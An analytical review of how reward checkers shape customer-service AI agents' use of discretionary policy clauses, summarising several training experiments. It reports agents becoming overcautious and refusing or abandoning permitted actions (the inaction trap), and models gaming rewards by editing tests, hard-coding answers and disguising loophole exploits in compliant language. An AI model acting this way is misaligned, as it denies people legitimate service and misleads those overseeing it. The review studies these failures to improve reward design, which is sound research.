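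Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, state the general principle. Let each attempt's reward be R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome score, Φ is a score for the steps taken on the way and β is its weight. The spread of rewards within a group is

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

If every attempt has the same outcome, whether all fail or all succeed, the first and last terms are zero, and the agent can learn only from differences in Φ. A clause that appears in neither O nor Φ adds nothing to the spread.

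Other terms in the reward can then determine the agent's choice. If the reward adds 0.1 for a satisfied customer, and only the customers who receive the certificate are satisfied, the five attempts with a certificate score 1.1 and the other three score 1. The advantages are +0.0375 and −0.0625. Dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.048 turns these small values into +0.77 and −1.29. A bonus of 0.01 would give the same two results, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. In this version of GRPO, a tiny bonus for satisfaction or for short conversations can therefore determine how the agent uses its discretion, as long as nothing else in the reward varies.

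A tie can also arise because the agent never tries the alternative. In DiSorbo and colleagues' experiment, some models refused sympathetic customers close to 100% of the time. If an agent grants an exception in 1% of attempts, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one grant is 1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%. The other 92% of groups contain only refusals, and even a checker that encodes the exception perfectly gives all eight the same score.

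Li and Shi built a task to show how hard this barrier is to overcome. An agent had to write to a protected file, but first it had to read another file and request access. The untrained model never followed these steps, even when its instructions included the rule. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended with no successes. After the researchers added one demonstration of the correct procedure, the agent learned to solve the task every time. An agent that always refuses late refunds may likewise need to see an exception granted before any reward can encourage it.

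### One hundred late refunds

Suppose 100 customers ask for refunds after the deadline, and the retailer would want to make an exception for 20 of them after reviewing every file. Each of three faulty rewards teaches an agent a different way to handle these requests.

| What happened to the clause | What the agent learns | Deserving customers refunded | Undeserving customers refused | Right decisions |
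|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker drops the exception | Always refuse | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 80 |
| Checker ignores lateness, and satisfied customers earn a bonus | Always refund | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20 |
| Exception becomes a week's grace | Refund until day 37 | 8 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 56 |

The 37-day agent refunds 8 deserving customers and 32 undeserving ones, which is 40% of each group. Refunding a random 40% of customers would do as well. None of the three agents distinguishes a good reason from a bad one, although their scores range from 20 to 80.

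Suppose 20 of 100 customers who ask for a refund deserve one. An agent that always refuses is right in 80 cases. An agent that reads each case and refunds 16 deserving and 8 undeserving customers is right in 88. If both also handle 900 ordinary conversations without a mistake, their overall scores are 98.0% and 98.8%, and a developer could easily mistake that gap for noise. Reporting the share of deserving customers who got a refund would make the difference obvious, because it is 0% for the first agent and 80% for the second.

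Training can also favour the worse agent. If the key is correct but the checker lacks the exception, the agent that reads each case scores 88 − 24λ over the 100 customers, because all 24 of its refunds count as violations. The agent that always refuses scores 80, so it does better once λ exceeds one third. If the checker includes the exception, only the 8 undeserved refunds count as violations, and the agent that reads each case stays ahead until λ reaches 1.

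### Training against a written policy

To test these predictions directly, researchers could train copies of one agent on the same written policy, each with a different checker for the certificate clause. They could then count how many certificates each copy sent to gold members and to customers who don't qualify. None of the closest training experiments, including those by Yu, Li and Shi, varied a discretion clause. Their evidence concerns exact procedures, overly strict rules and rules with gaps.

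Yu's main experiment trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on banking, travel and office tasks from AgentDojo. The checker was a gate that NOMOS had compiled from short written policies. The agent learned first from its own successful runs that contained no forbidden call, then from 113 pairs of runs, each pair on the same task. The preferred run in each pair completed the task without a violation, and the rejected run was cut off just after its first forbidden call. This second stage raises the probability of the preferred run relative to that of the rejected one.

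On tasks held out from training, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, averaged over three training runs. Yu also varied the rejected examples to find what caused the improvement.

| Rejected examples | Share that contained a violation | Violating runs after training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without violations | 0% | 31.9% |
| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% |
| Runs with a forbidden call | 100% | 10.3% |

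So the agent learned from the checker's verdicts, and not just from seeing good and bad runs. It needed only 28 pairs to cut violations to 17.3%, from 29.5% after the first stage of training. This is encouraging if the checker matches the written policy, but it also means that a few dozen wrong verdicts might be enough to teach the agent the wrong rule.

Part of the improvement came from avoidance. The agent gave up some permitted actions along with the forbidden ones.

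| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, all three areas | 35.5% | 39.9% |
| Tasks that require a change, all three areas | 21.5% | 21.1% |
| Tasks that require a change, travel only | 64.3% | 0% |
| Permitted payments per 100 banking runs | 24.4 | 2.2 |
| Permitted calendar entries per 100 travel runs | 16.7 | 0 |

The first two rows would reassure most developers. In the average, the agent's improvement on office tasks masks its complete failure on travel tasks. The travel figure comes from two held-out tasks, both of which need a calendar entry, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures occur. The fall in payments also overstates the harm. The checker permitted any payment to someone already in the account history, including some that the user had not requested, and the agent was right to stop making those.

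### An airline agent that changed nothing

Yu also trained an agent on the τ² airline tasks, with a more extreme result. After preference training, the agent made no state-changing calls in 60 simulations, such as cancelling a booking, changing a flight or issuing a certificate, so it broke none of the rules on those actions.

| Airline agent | Success rate | State-changing calls per simulation |
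|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.7% | 3.20 |
| Trained on successful runs | 40.0% | 0.78 |
| Then trained on pairs labelled by the checker | 31.7% | 0 |
| Then trained on pairs chosen without the checker | 30.0% | 0.40 |

A developer who compared only the untrained agent with the final one would see success rise by ten percentage points. Yu found the problem by counting calls. An agent that changes nothing can pass only when the database should end up unchanged, for example because the customer asked for something the airline forbids. About a third of the simulations must have been like this. The inactive agent's success rate is also very close to that of the agent in the bottom row, which still acted occasionally.

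This probably happened because the rejected runs contained many of the same changes that the tasks required. A hardened clause may have made it worse. Yu labeled the runs with the 16 hand-written airline rules, which require a separate "yes" for every change, so the agent may have learned to avoid some actions that violate the policy only on this strict reading. Yu didn't train a second agent with the looser reading, so the size of this effect is unknown. Each row also comes from a single training run, and the successful runs used in training included some of the same tasks as the test.

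The airline result also illustrates a condition Yu sets for this kind of training, that success must not already imply compliance. On the airline tasks, 95% to 99% of successful runs already followed the checker's rules, because a forbidden change usually also makes the final database wrong. The agent therefore learned little from the removal of the few successful runs that broke the rules. The checker's verdicts added new information only about failed runs, and training on those led to inaction.

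### Permitted and forbidden contexts

Yu's other condition is that a restricted action must appear in both permitted and forbidden contexts. If every payment in the examples is forbidden, "never pay" fits the data as well as "pay only the people the user named", so the agent has no reason to learn the more complicated rule.

The training data contained no approved use of the ordinary payment tool, and the agent almost stopped using it. File creation had 81 legitimate uses in the data and stayed nearly constant, at 8.4 calls per 100 runs before training and 8.0 after. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because no rule discouraged file creation. In travel, calendar entries had 25 legitimate uses and the agent still stopped creating them, so legitimate examples don't always preserve a tool's use. Yu tried limiting the rejected examples for each tool to twice its number of legitimate uses.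 Overall task completion rose to 43.9%, but the agent still solved neither of the travel tasks that need a calendar entry.

Another test placed the agent in 41 situations where it could call a restricted tool with a permitted target, call it with a forbidden target, or not call it.

| Next action | Untrained agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted call | 8 | 10 |
| Forbidden call | 23 | 0 |
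| No such call | 10 | 31 |

The ten permitted calls that the trained agent made were all payments or emails, so it had learned to tell permitted calls from forbidden ones for those tools. It withheld every hotel booking and calendar entry, including the permitted ones. Thirteen of the 41 situations began with conversations that also appeared in its rejected examples, which probably made the forbidden calls easier to recognise.

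The condition matters for discretion clauses because the checker determines which contexts count as permitted. If the checker keeps the airline's ban on other compensation but drops the certificate clause, a developer could add a thousand eligible customers to the training data and the checker would still approve no certificates.

Something similar happened in Yu's banking tasks. Of 570 successful training runs across the three areas, 71 contained a call that the checker would refuse. In 26 of those, that call was the change the user had asked for. One user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the agent took the account number from the bill. The checker refused the payment because it accepted only recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in the account history. A clerk with the same instruction would have paid the bill. Some calendar events also failed because the user hadn't stated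 the title or every participant.

Yu left these 26 runs out of the approved examples. The tasks also contributed no preference pairs, because no run on them counted as both successful and compliant. The excluded runs contained the only successful uses of the ordinary payment tool. The overly narrow rule therefore removed the evidence that payments were sometimes right, and the agent largely stopped making them.

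Another rule checked whether the user had requested a change by looking for one of twelve words, such as "update", "schedule" or "cancel". A travel user asked the agent to "add an event", and "add" wasn't on the list. When the gate ran live, it cut the untrained agent's success on travel tasks that require a change from 64.3% to 21.4%. Yu recommends replaying the untrained agent's runs through the checker before training to find requested changes that the checker refuses. This replay found all the cases above, though Yu had trained with the rules unchanged. It would miss any exception that the untrained agent never tries to grant.

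### How well agents learn exact procedures

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents more favourable evidence for rule-based rewards. It uses a temporal logic to write rules about the order, number and content of tool calls, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". An agent's compliance score is the weighted share of rules that its run satisfies, so an agent that follows most of a procedure earns partial credit.

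They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Half the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the correct answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference run. On kinds of procedure absent from training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 62.8% to 80.3%. When the researchers gave the tools unfamiliar names, correct answers rose from 23.1% to 61.5%. The agent had therefore learned something about following procedures in general. Because the researchers used all three parts of the reward together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding compliance.

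These tasks are much tidier than customer service because the tools perform integer arithmetic and each task has one correct procedure. Elkoussy and Perez take the rules for each task from its reference run, which works because no other run is meant to be correct. In customer service, the same method would harden a free choice into a requirement. If an agent may look up either the customer or the booking first, and the reference run starts with the customer, the ordering rule would penalise an agent that starts with the booking. Elkoussy and Perez say they did not study how mistakes in the rules affect training, but an agent that learns correct procedures this readily would probably learn incorrect ones just as readily.

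### Penalties and inaction

Li and Shi found that penalties do not always make an agent inactive like the airline agent. In their method, a program penalises each forbidden action and gives credit for required steps, while a separate reward depends on the outcome. On a set of command-line tasks, an agent trained with a penalty for destructive commands committed 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 for an agent trained on outcomes alone. The penalised agent also issued about 13 productive commands per attempt instead of 4. Neither agent solved many tasks (about 10% and 12%), so a more capable agent might respond differently.

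The penalty did cause passivity when there was no reward for the outcome. In a theorem-proving experiment, a model penalised for failed proof steps, with no reward for finished proofs, stopped making real attempts, and its success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules.

The trap can also appear in customer service. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the τ-bench airline tasks with several rewards. Within a few rounds of training, generic rules such as "confirm before calling" made the agent stop placing risky tool calls. Rules taken from the airline's policy, such as the ban on changing basic economy bookings, mostly avoided this problem but didn't improve on the outcome reward alone. Over 20 rounds, the agent's average score rose from 0.10 to 0.35 with the policy rules and from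 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward.

Li and Shi explain that the rules determine which changes are valid, and the remaining difficulty is working out which valid change the customer wants. Discretion presents a similar difficulty. Once an agent stays within the conditions for a certificate, a more accurate test of those conditions can't help it judge when a customer would welcome the gesture.

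They also tried having the model criticise its own conversations. Its criticism was better than the policy rules at predicting which rule-abiding conversations had failed, scoring 0.63 against 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when they used it as a training reward, the agent's score fell to zero. In a separate service task, Li and Shi blame the failure of a similar critic on its false alarms, which made up about 6% of its verdicts. The critic was the same small model as the agent, so the result is weak evidence about how a stronger, independent judge would perform.

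Li and Shi's remedies for inaction include pairing each penalty with credit for the compliant action. This suits a duty, such as identifying a customer before changing a booking, but not a permission. If every valid certificate earned credit, sending $50 would score higher than sending nothing, though the two would otherwise score the same. The agent would learn to treat "may" as "should" and send a certificate whenever it could.

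### Whether the habit spreads

An agent that learns from a faulty rule may apply the lesson to cases the rule never covered. Yu tested how well a correct lesson transfers by training an agent on banking and travel tasks and testing it on office tasks, which had their own policy. Violations on the office tasks fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. Most of the drop came from two tools that the travel tasks also use, for sending emails and creating calendar events. Results were mixed on the tools found only in the office tasks, where forbidden file deletions rose from 3.9% to 8.3% of runs. If wrong lessons transfer in the same way, an agent that learns not to issue certificates for delayed flights might also stop issuing them for cancelled flights, since it uses the same tool for both.

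A dropped restriction raises a different worry, that an agent that benefits from one gap will look for others. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with arithmetic puzzles. The model can edit both the file that contains the puzzle and the file that contains the test for checking the answer. The reward depends only on whether the test passes, so the model can earn it by changing the target number or by making the test accept anything. The equivalent in customer service would be writing a false date on a damage report.

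Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models, and six of them got better at the puzzles instead of learning to cheat. A gap in the checker is therefore not always enough to teach a model to cheat. But when they fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning, most of the larger models that previously had not learned to cheat did so, and two of them reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%. The fine-tuning data included every solution from the stronger model that passed the test, and 1.2% of those had passed by cheating.

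The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Among one model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% before any training to 41% afterwards. The model had learned to rewrite the test, but on HumanEval it wrote the expected answers into its code instead. Another language model identified the cheating, and its labels agreed only moderately to substantially with people's. Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends beyond programming.

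Developers of service agents often select training examples by score, which is how the cheating got into the data here. A developer who reused every full-reward retail conversation would include the 13 in which Palumbo and colleagues found a violation that the reward didn't score. Removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning kept Khalifa and colleagues' model from cheating during later training, but identifying those solutions requires a check that the reward lacks.

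In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) come closest to an experiment on dropped clauses. They took 32 real regulations, removed amendments that legislators, courts or companies had later made to close loopholes, and trained a model to earn a high score under the remaining rules. In one case, the model played a traveller seeking cheap flights under an airline contract without its later restrictions. Its plan included "hidden-city" tickets, where a passenger books a connecting flight and gets off at the connection because the longer route costs less. The plan exploited gaps that nine of the ten missing amendments would have closed.

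Across all 32 regulations, the trained model found the loopholes behind 61.25% of the missing amendments. The same number of plans from the untrained model covered 53.75%, so reinforcement learning explains only part of the result. Multiplying the existing penalties by up to 20 delayed the first exploit but had little effect on the total. This fits the formula, in which a larger λ has no effect on conduct that v doesn't count. In longer runs, Liu and colleagues kept adding rules against the exploits the model had found, but its later plans often used the same exploits in more compliant-sounding language.

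The comparison with service agents is imperfect. The model wrote plans for another model to simulate and didn't make tool calls itself. It could read the scoring rules, which a service agent normally can't. Training gave extra reward for beating the previous best score. The missing amendments were mostly restrictions, so the experiment provides no evidence about dropped exceptions. Liu and colleagues also removed the amendments from the text the model read, whereas a service agent still has a clause in its instructions after the checker drops it. None of these experiments measured how long an agent keeps following a written clause once its reward no longer depends on it.

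## Reward designs that leave room for judgment

An agent trained against a reward checker learns the checker's version of each clause. To preserve the company's version, a developer needs a reward that doesn't turn every open clause into a fixed condition, a duty or a ban. The easiest option is to give no score when a case depends on a clause that the checker can't express. The developer can also accept several outcomes, consult a language model or past staff decisions, or take the decision away from the agent.

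### Withholding the score

To withhold scores, a developer has to list the clauses that the checker leaves out and then find the conversations whose scores depend on them. One method is to score each conversation twice, once as if the missing exception applied and once as if it didn't. A refund on day 12 gets the same score both times. A refund on day 45 to the customer who spent a month in hospital gets two different scores, so the checker withholds the score.

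Some programming languages distinguish "no answer" from "no". *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) builds on Catala, a language for writing statutes as code, in which a general rule can have exceptions. If two exceptions produce a result, the program reports a conflict, and if neither the rule nor an exception applies, it reports a gap. A reward checker could withhold the score in both cases, but it still wouldn't account for a clause that nobody had encoded.

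Ambiguous wording needs a different test. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, have a language model judge the same conversation under 12 different ways of reading a rule, then measure how much the verdicts differ:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of the 12 readings that lead to verdict y. With two possible verdicts, D is 0 when all the readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. A 9–3 split gives 0.81 and an 8–4 split gives 0.92. He and colleagues count 0.9 or more as high disagreement, so a checker with the same cutoff would withhold the score when the split was 8–4 or closer.

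If the checker can't judge some of the agent's attempts at a customer's case, it has to withhold the score for all of them. Suppose the agent handles the hospital case eight times, refunding in three attempts and refusing in five. If the checker gives the refusals 1 and no score to the refunds, but the software records "no score" as 0, the average is 0.625. The refunds then get an advantage of −0.625 and the refusals +0.375, so the agent learns to refuse. Giving all eight attempts the same score, or leaving the customer out of that round of training, avoids this.

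*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* provides the closest measurement. It tests a reward that gives an agent credit for including the facts that a human operator told the customer, and compares counting every such fact with skipping those that couldn't be verified from the agent's own sources. Skipping them cut the share of answers flagged for unsupported or rule-breaking content from 39.1% to 32.5%, but the share of responses that addressed what the customer wanted also fell, from 72.6% to 68.3%.

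Withholding reward on cases that require judgment can't teach the agent judgment, because it gets no feedback on them. It keeps its underlying model's habits in those cases. For example, it may always refuse to accept a torn shirt but make different decisions about the same headphones across conversations.

Withholding scores can also teach a wrong lesson indirectly. If the checker withholds scores for every customer who qualifies for the $50 certificate, it scores certificates only when they are forbidden. The agent may then stop sending any, much as Yu's banking agent nearly stopped making payments. A developer who withholds scores should check whether the scored cases still include some approved uses of each tool.

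### Accepting more than one outcome

A developer can keep those approved uses by replacing the single answer key with a set of acceptable endings. This applies Program B's approach to answer keys. The reward is 1 if the final database matches any ending in the set and 0 otherwise. For the gold member who meets every condition, the set contains two endings, one with a $50 certificate and one without. A $200 certificate still scores 0.

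Ambiguous clauses make it harder to define the set of acceptable outcomes. Ethan Martin, the customer in Task 27, kept his booking, so sending him $150 complies with the policy only on the lenient reading. If the developer accepts every outcome that some reasonable reading allows, the agent earns full reward for an action that the airline may have forbidden, but accepting only what every reading allows means the agent loses reward for an action that may have been fine. Leaving that one customer unscored until the airline clarifies the clause avoids both mistakes.

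The set also doesn't enforce consistency. If an agent sends the certificate to 60% of eligible customers at random, two customers in identical positions will be treated differently with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%, yet every conversation earns a reward of 1. Every conversation would also earn 1 if the agent gave the certificate to customers who shout and not to polite ones. Each decision is within the agent's discretion, and the unfairness is visible only across conversations, while the reward is computed from one conversation at a time.

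A penalty for inconsistency hardens a discretionary clause into a fixed rule that nobody at the airline chose. Suppose that in eight attempts at the same customer's case, the agent sends a $50 certificate five times and nothing three times. Each attempt starts with a reward of 1 and loses 0.1 times the share of the other seven attempts that ended differently. An attempt with a certificate loses 0.1 × 3/7 and scores about 0.957, while an attempt without one loses 0.1 × 5/7 and scores about 0.929. Training then favours the certificate only because the agent already sent it more often. If the agent had started with three certificates out of eight, the same penalty would have pushed it towards never sending one.

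It seems better to check consistency outside the reward. The company could run the same case with different customer names and tones of voice and compare how often the agent makes the gesture. If loud customers get it more often, the company can decide what to tell the agent.

A small extra reward can still determine how the agent uses its discretion, as in the earlier example with a satisfaction bonus. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* uses a version of GRPO that limits this problem because it doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The bonus would still push the agent towards certificates, but more slowly.

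### Letting a model read the conversation

Database comparisons can't show whether a customer asked for compensation. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a language model for this kind of question. The verifier runs each time an agent proposes a tool call that would change the database. It reads the whole conversation, the written policy and a checklist for that tool, which another model generated from the policy. It marks each item as met or not met, then either passes the call or blocks it and reports what is missing to the agent.

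Kang and colleagues count 43 separate requirements in the τ² airline policy and find that 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier look-up, including six of the seven in the section on refunds and compensation. They also prove that a checker that sees only the tool call has an unavoidable extra squared error. If p is the probability that a call complies, given the call and everything before it, this extra error is the average variance of p among calls that look the same. Suppose customers requested half of all $50 certificates, and nothing else about compliance is in doubt. A checker that sees only the call can do no better than guess 50%, for a squared error of 0.25, while one that reads the conversation correctly has an error of 0.

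When the researchers removed the dialogue from one version of the verifier, the agent failed all 104 simulations in which the customer's request required a change to the database, whereas it passed 26% with the dialogue included.

They tested the full system with three agents, each paired with a verifier from the same model. The table gives the share of tasks each agent passed in all four attempts, without and with the verifier.

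| Agent | All 50 airline tasks | 24 tasks where it should refuse | 26 tasks that need a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% → 58% | 75% → 100% | 19.2% → 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 78% | 95.8% → 100% | 50% → 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% → 60% | 75% → 100% | 23.1% → 23.1% |

Most of the improvement came from refusals. On tasks that need a change, the combined effect for the three agents was not statistically significant. Success still meant matching the benchmark's expected result, so the figures don't show whether the verifier handles discretion well.

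Kang and colleagues built the verifier to protect live systems, and it works without any training. A developer could use its verdicts as a reward by counting each blocked call as a violation. The added expense and running time would be manageable. With GPT 5.4, the verifier added about 1.1 cents and 13 seconds per conversation, which comes to about $385 and 123 hours for 4,270 conversations with eight attempts each, though many conversations could run at once.

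The verifier's mistakes matter more, because an agent would learn from them. In one task, the customer said "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the verifier blocked the call because the reply wasn't just the word "yes". Gemini passed that task four times out of four without the verifier and once with it. An agent trained on such verdicts would learn to keep asking customers to confirm until they replied with only "yes".

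Some of this strictness came from the checklist. Kang and colleagues compared its 48 items with the policy and found that five were stricter than the text, including two with no basis in it. A model had introduced this strictness while summarising the policy. When the verifier had only the checklist and had to block a call if any item was unmet, it blocked 60.1% of calls. When it also had the original policy and could treat the checklist as advice, it blocked 44.1%, and success on tasks that need a change rose from 28.8% to 44.2% of attempts. The comparison changed two things at once, but it suggests that a judge should see the original policy and not just a summary.

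The verifier also made the opposite error. It once accepted an agent's mistaken claim that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference, although the airline's software had rejected the payment for lack of funds. If the same verifier supplied the reward, an agent could learn that stating "I have confirmed the delay" earns as much as confirming it. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring the verifier to cite a tool result for every fact that the database holds.

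### Rubrics and agents that please the judge

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* describes an agent trained to answer customers' questions about a bank's referral bonuses. GPT-5.5 graded the agent's replies during training, and its judgments became the reward. The researchers tried several versions of the reward.

In an early version, the judge gave a single compliance score. The researchers later replaced this with a rubric of specific yes-or-no checks. They wrote 14 checks based on recurring complaints from professional assessors who had reviewed 674 of the agent's answers. One check, for example, was whether the agent disclosed bonus information it should have withheld. The researchers kept the ten checks that flagged more than 5% of the agent's answers and flagged the agent clearly more often than human operators.

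This selection rule helps protect against hardening. If experienced staff break a supposed rule as often as the agent does, the rule is probably stricter than company practice. With the rest of the reward unchanged, switching to the rubric cut flagged answers from 12.3% to 8.1% and raised intent match, the share of responses that addressed the customer's need, from 60.5% to 70.5%. The rubric also penalised responses that missed the customer's need, which probably explains some of the gain in intent match.

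It is harder to say how far a developer can trust such a judge. The researchers compared GPT-5.5's flags with human reviewers' on 1,025 answers. Of the answers the judge flagged, 83% were also flagged by at least one person, and the judge flagged 74% of the answers that people had flagged. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.378, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers then examined all 291 disagreements. In 103, the judge had missed a real error. In 110, the human label was wrong, mostly because the annotation software had corrupted currency symbols. Another 67 involved harmless additions that the judge's instructions required it to flag, and 11 had other causes. Correcting the 110 faulty labels raised agreement to 0.619. The human labels were therefore an unreliable standard for the judge, but the judge also missed real errors in about as many cases.

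Using a different judge would also have changed the standard. GPT-5.5 flagged 8.6% of the final agent's answers, while Kimi K3, another developer's model, flagged 1.5%. All four judges tested preferred this agent to one trained by imitation, so comparisons were more consistent across judges than absolute scores, as in *DRIP-R*.

The clearest case of an agent scoring well with its judge but doing worse with customers involved style. The researchers wrote templates of good operator replies and rewarded the agent for following their structure, detail and tone. The judge measured style fairly well, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.63 with people on which of two replies was better. The resulting agent beat the final one in 74.2% of comparisons against the templates, but style wasn't what customers needed. With real customers, it closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, compared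 with 84.4% for the final agent, and GPT-5.5 flagged 23.5% of its answers.

A service company could easily repeat this when scoring discretion. A rubric item such as "the agent showed flexibility" would reward issuing certificates, while "the agent protected the company's interests" would reward refusing them. Both items sound reasonable, and a judge might apply both reliably. For the $50 certificate, it is safer to have the judge check only whether the customer requested compensation and whether the agent confirmed the delay, and to leave the decision to issue or refuse it unscored.

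### Learning from past staff decisions

Training an agent on past staff decisions seems to avoid having to describe good judgment, because the agent can learn from examples. DiSorbo and colleagues took this approach when they fine-tuned a model on people's answers. Real staff records are messier, as *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* shows in detail.

The researchers split 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and had a GPT-5.2 agent check each one against the company's documents and customer records. The agent fully verified 74.8% of the claims, and only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved item. The operators were seldom wrong. They could see records and internal information that the agent couldn't, and about half of the unverified claims concerned customer data. About 480 more concerned service decisions and procedures, such as whether the company would reconsider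 a refusal. In a test on 100 examples, about a third of the gaps the agent reported weren't real.

The missing records are a serious problem when an agent has to learn discretion. Suppose an operator sends one gold member a certificate because this is her third delay in a month, and sends nothing to another whose flights have all been on time. If the agent sees only the current booking, the two cases look alike and the decisions look random. The agent may then learn to send certificates at the average rate, or to base its decision on an irrelevant detail that happened to differ between the cases.

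The researchers' answer was to reward individual claims instead of copying whole replies. The core of the final reward is

R = min(1, p(0.3 + 0.7c) + b) × (0.4 + 0.6(1 − v))

where p is the share of the agent's claims that its own evidence supports, c is how much of the operator's verified content it covers, b is a small bonus for looking up the right documents, and v is the severity of rule violations, from 0 to 1. (A further factor penalises overlong or malformed output.) The last bracket acts as a compliance gate. It never falls below 0.4, so even the worst violations leave the agent 40% of its reward.

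A soft gate helps when the judge is unreliable, because a false alarm removes only part of the reward. But it also lets the agent trade compliance for content. With b = 0 and p = 1, a complete answer with one forbidden disclosure, which has a weight of 0.5 in v, scores 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. An answer that breaks no rule but covers only half of the verified content scores 0.65. The agent scores highest when its answer is both complete and compliant, but if it has to choose between these two answers, the one with the violation earns more.

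| Training method | Text answers flagged | Intent match | Conversations given a text answer | Closed without an operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% | Not tested |
| Imitating operator replies with unverified claims removed | 23.7% | 55.2% | 74.6% | Not tested |
| Imitating filtered GPT-5.5 conversations | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% | 82.2% |
| Claim-level reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% | 84.4% |

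The first three columns come from 500 recorded conversations and the last from a nine-day trial with customers. The agent with the claim-level reward answered far more often than the one that imitated GPT-5.5. The two gave flagged answers in a similar share of conversations (7.6% and 8.2%), but the first gave many more unflagged answers. Human reviewers, working independently of GPT-5.5, found critical errors in 0.9% of the claim-level agent's conversations and 3.1% of the imitating agent's.

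The main drawback is that intent match fell from 80.4% with imitation to 71.5%. More than a quarter of responses missed the customer's need in some way, for example by ignoring a complaint or asking a needless question. A reward for supported facts makes an agent more careful about facts, but understanding what a customer needs is a different skill.

In the work on imitating operators, the researchers removed every claim that the agent couldn't verify, and the remaining text was accurate but often irrelevant. A decision record without its reasons could have the same fault.

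In a separate test, the new agent closed 80.8% of conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3% for the company's old scripted bot. This comparison overstates the effect of the reward, because the new agent also had better documents and tools. The 2.2-point lead over the imitation agent in the trial is a fairer measure of that effect. The agent could only look things up, so none of these results involves a decision to spend the company's money.

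To apply the method to the certificate, a developer would need to be careful about what counts as verified content. If the operator sent $50 and the reward credits the agent for doing the same, one person's choice becomes the correct answer for that customer. The developer could instead take only the facts from past conversations, such as the amount and the conditions, and accept the agent's decision to send the certificate or not.

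### Canons and precedents

Lawyers agree on how to interpret texts, which limits disagreement without removing judgment. He et al. tested whether this works for models. They took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and asked five open models whether chatbot responses complied with each one. For 20 of the principles, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

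They then chose the five principles with the most disagreement and repeated the test on 5,000 conversations, adding one of 12 reading instructions to each prompt. Two of the instructions were to read narrowly or broadly, and the other ten came from more specific canons of legal interpretation. Disagreement on all five principles was at or near its highest without an instruction. Many of the canons reduced disagreement about a principle against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a principle about desiring humanity's benefit.

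Agreement among the models doesn't show that their answer is right. If a judge reads the certificate clause narrowly, Ethan Martin needs to change his booking first, and if it reads the clause broadly, he probably doesn't. Telling the judge to read the clause one way or the other would make the reward more stable, but the developer would then be the one resolving the ambiguity in the airline's policy. He et al. also found that the five models lean towards broad readings by default, so a developer who doesn't specify a reading may get the lenient one without knowing it.

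A traditional canon of interpretation holds that "may" grants a choice and "shall" imposes a duty. If a policy says an agent "may" offer a certificate, a judge instructed to apply this canon should accept the agent's response whether or not it offers one.

Precedents work on single cases. Heydari and Leowald draw on the philosopher John Horty, who treats a past decision as a ranking of reasons. Suppose a park bans vehicles, and a court has held that a moped counts as one because the danger its speed poses to pedestrians outweighs its recreational use. The same two reasons apply to a motorised scooter, so the court has to ban it too. Only the recreational reason applies to a child's tricycle, so the court has to allow it. An ambulance involves a reason that no court has weighed, so the next court is free to decide.

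A retailer could treat "extenuating circumstances" the same way. If a supervisor granted the hospital patient a late refund because he physically couldn't return the goods, the same reason covers a customer cut off by a flood, but not one who forgot. A customer whose spouse went to jail has a new reason, so the checker withholds the score until a supervisor decides. The clause gradually becomes more definite through decisions on real cases instead of a developer's guesses. He and colleagues discuss precedent but didn't test it, and a judge model would still have to decide whether two customers' reasons are the same.

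Precedent suits weak discretion better than strong discretion, because a goodwill gesture to one gold member is no longer discretionary if it obliges the airline to do the same for the next.

### Checking the shape of the reasoning

Heydari and Leowald also propose a check that leaves the judgment to the model. Their example is a five-factor test that US courts use to decide whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. One factor is whether the activity is economic. A language model marks each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and must give a reason. A small program then checks that the model addressed every factor in the right order and that its answers don't contradict one another. The program doesn't check whether the activity is actually economic.

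For a late refund request, the form might have fields for what prevented the customer from acting, how long the obstacle lasted, the available evidence, and whether the customer returned the goods soon afterwards. The agent would earn the reward only if it completed the form and made a decision that followed from it. This design would penalize an agent that refuses everybody without considering their reasons, which few other designs do.

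Heydari and Leowald argue that a formal verifier is hard to game because it can't reward anything it can't certify. That is true of a deadline calculation but not of the open part of the form, where the program certifies only that an answer exists. An agent could write "no evidence" in every case and refuse every refund while still passing the check. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that their system doesn't guarantee the premises, and they have not yet benchmarked it. Their training proposal concerns a model that translates law into code, so using the same check to train a service agent would go beyond what they propose.

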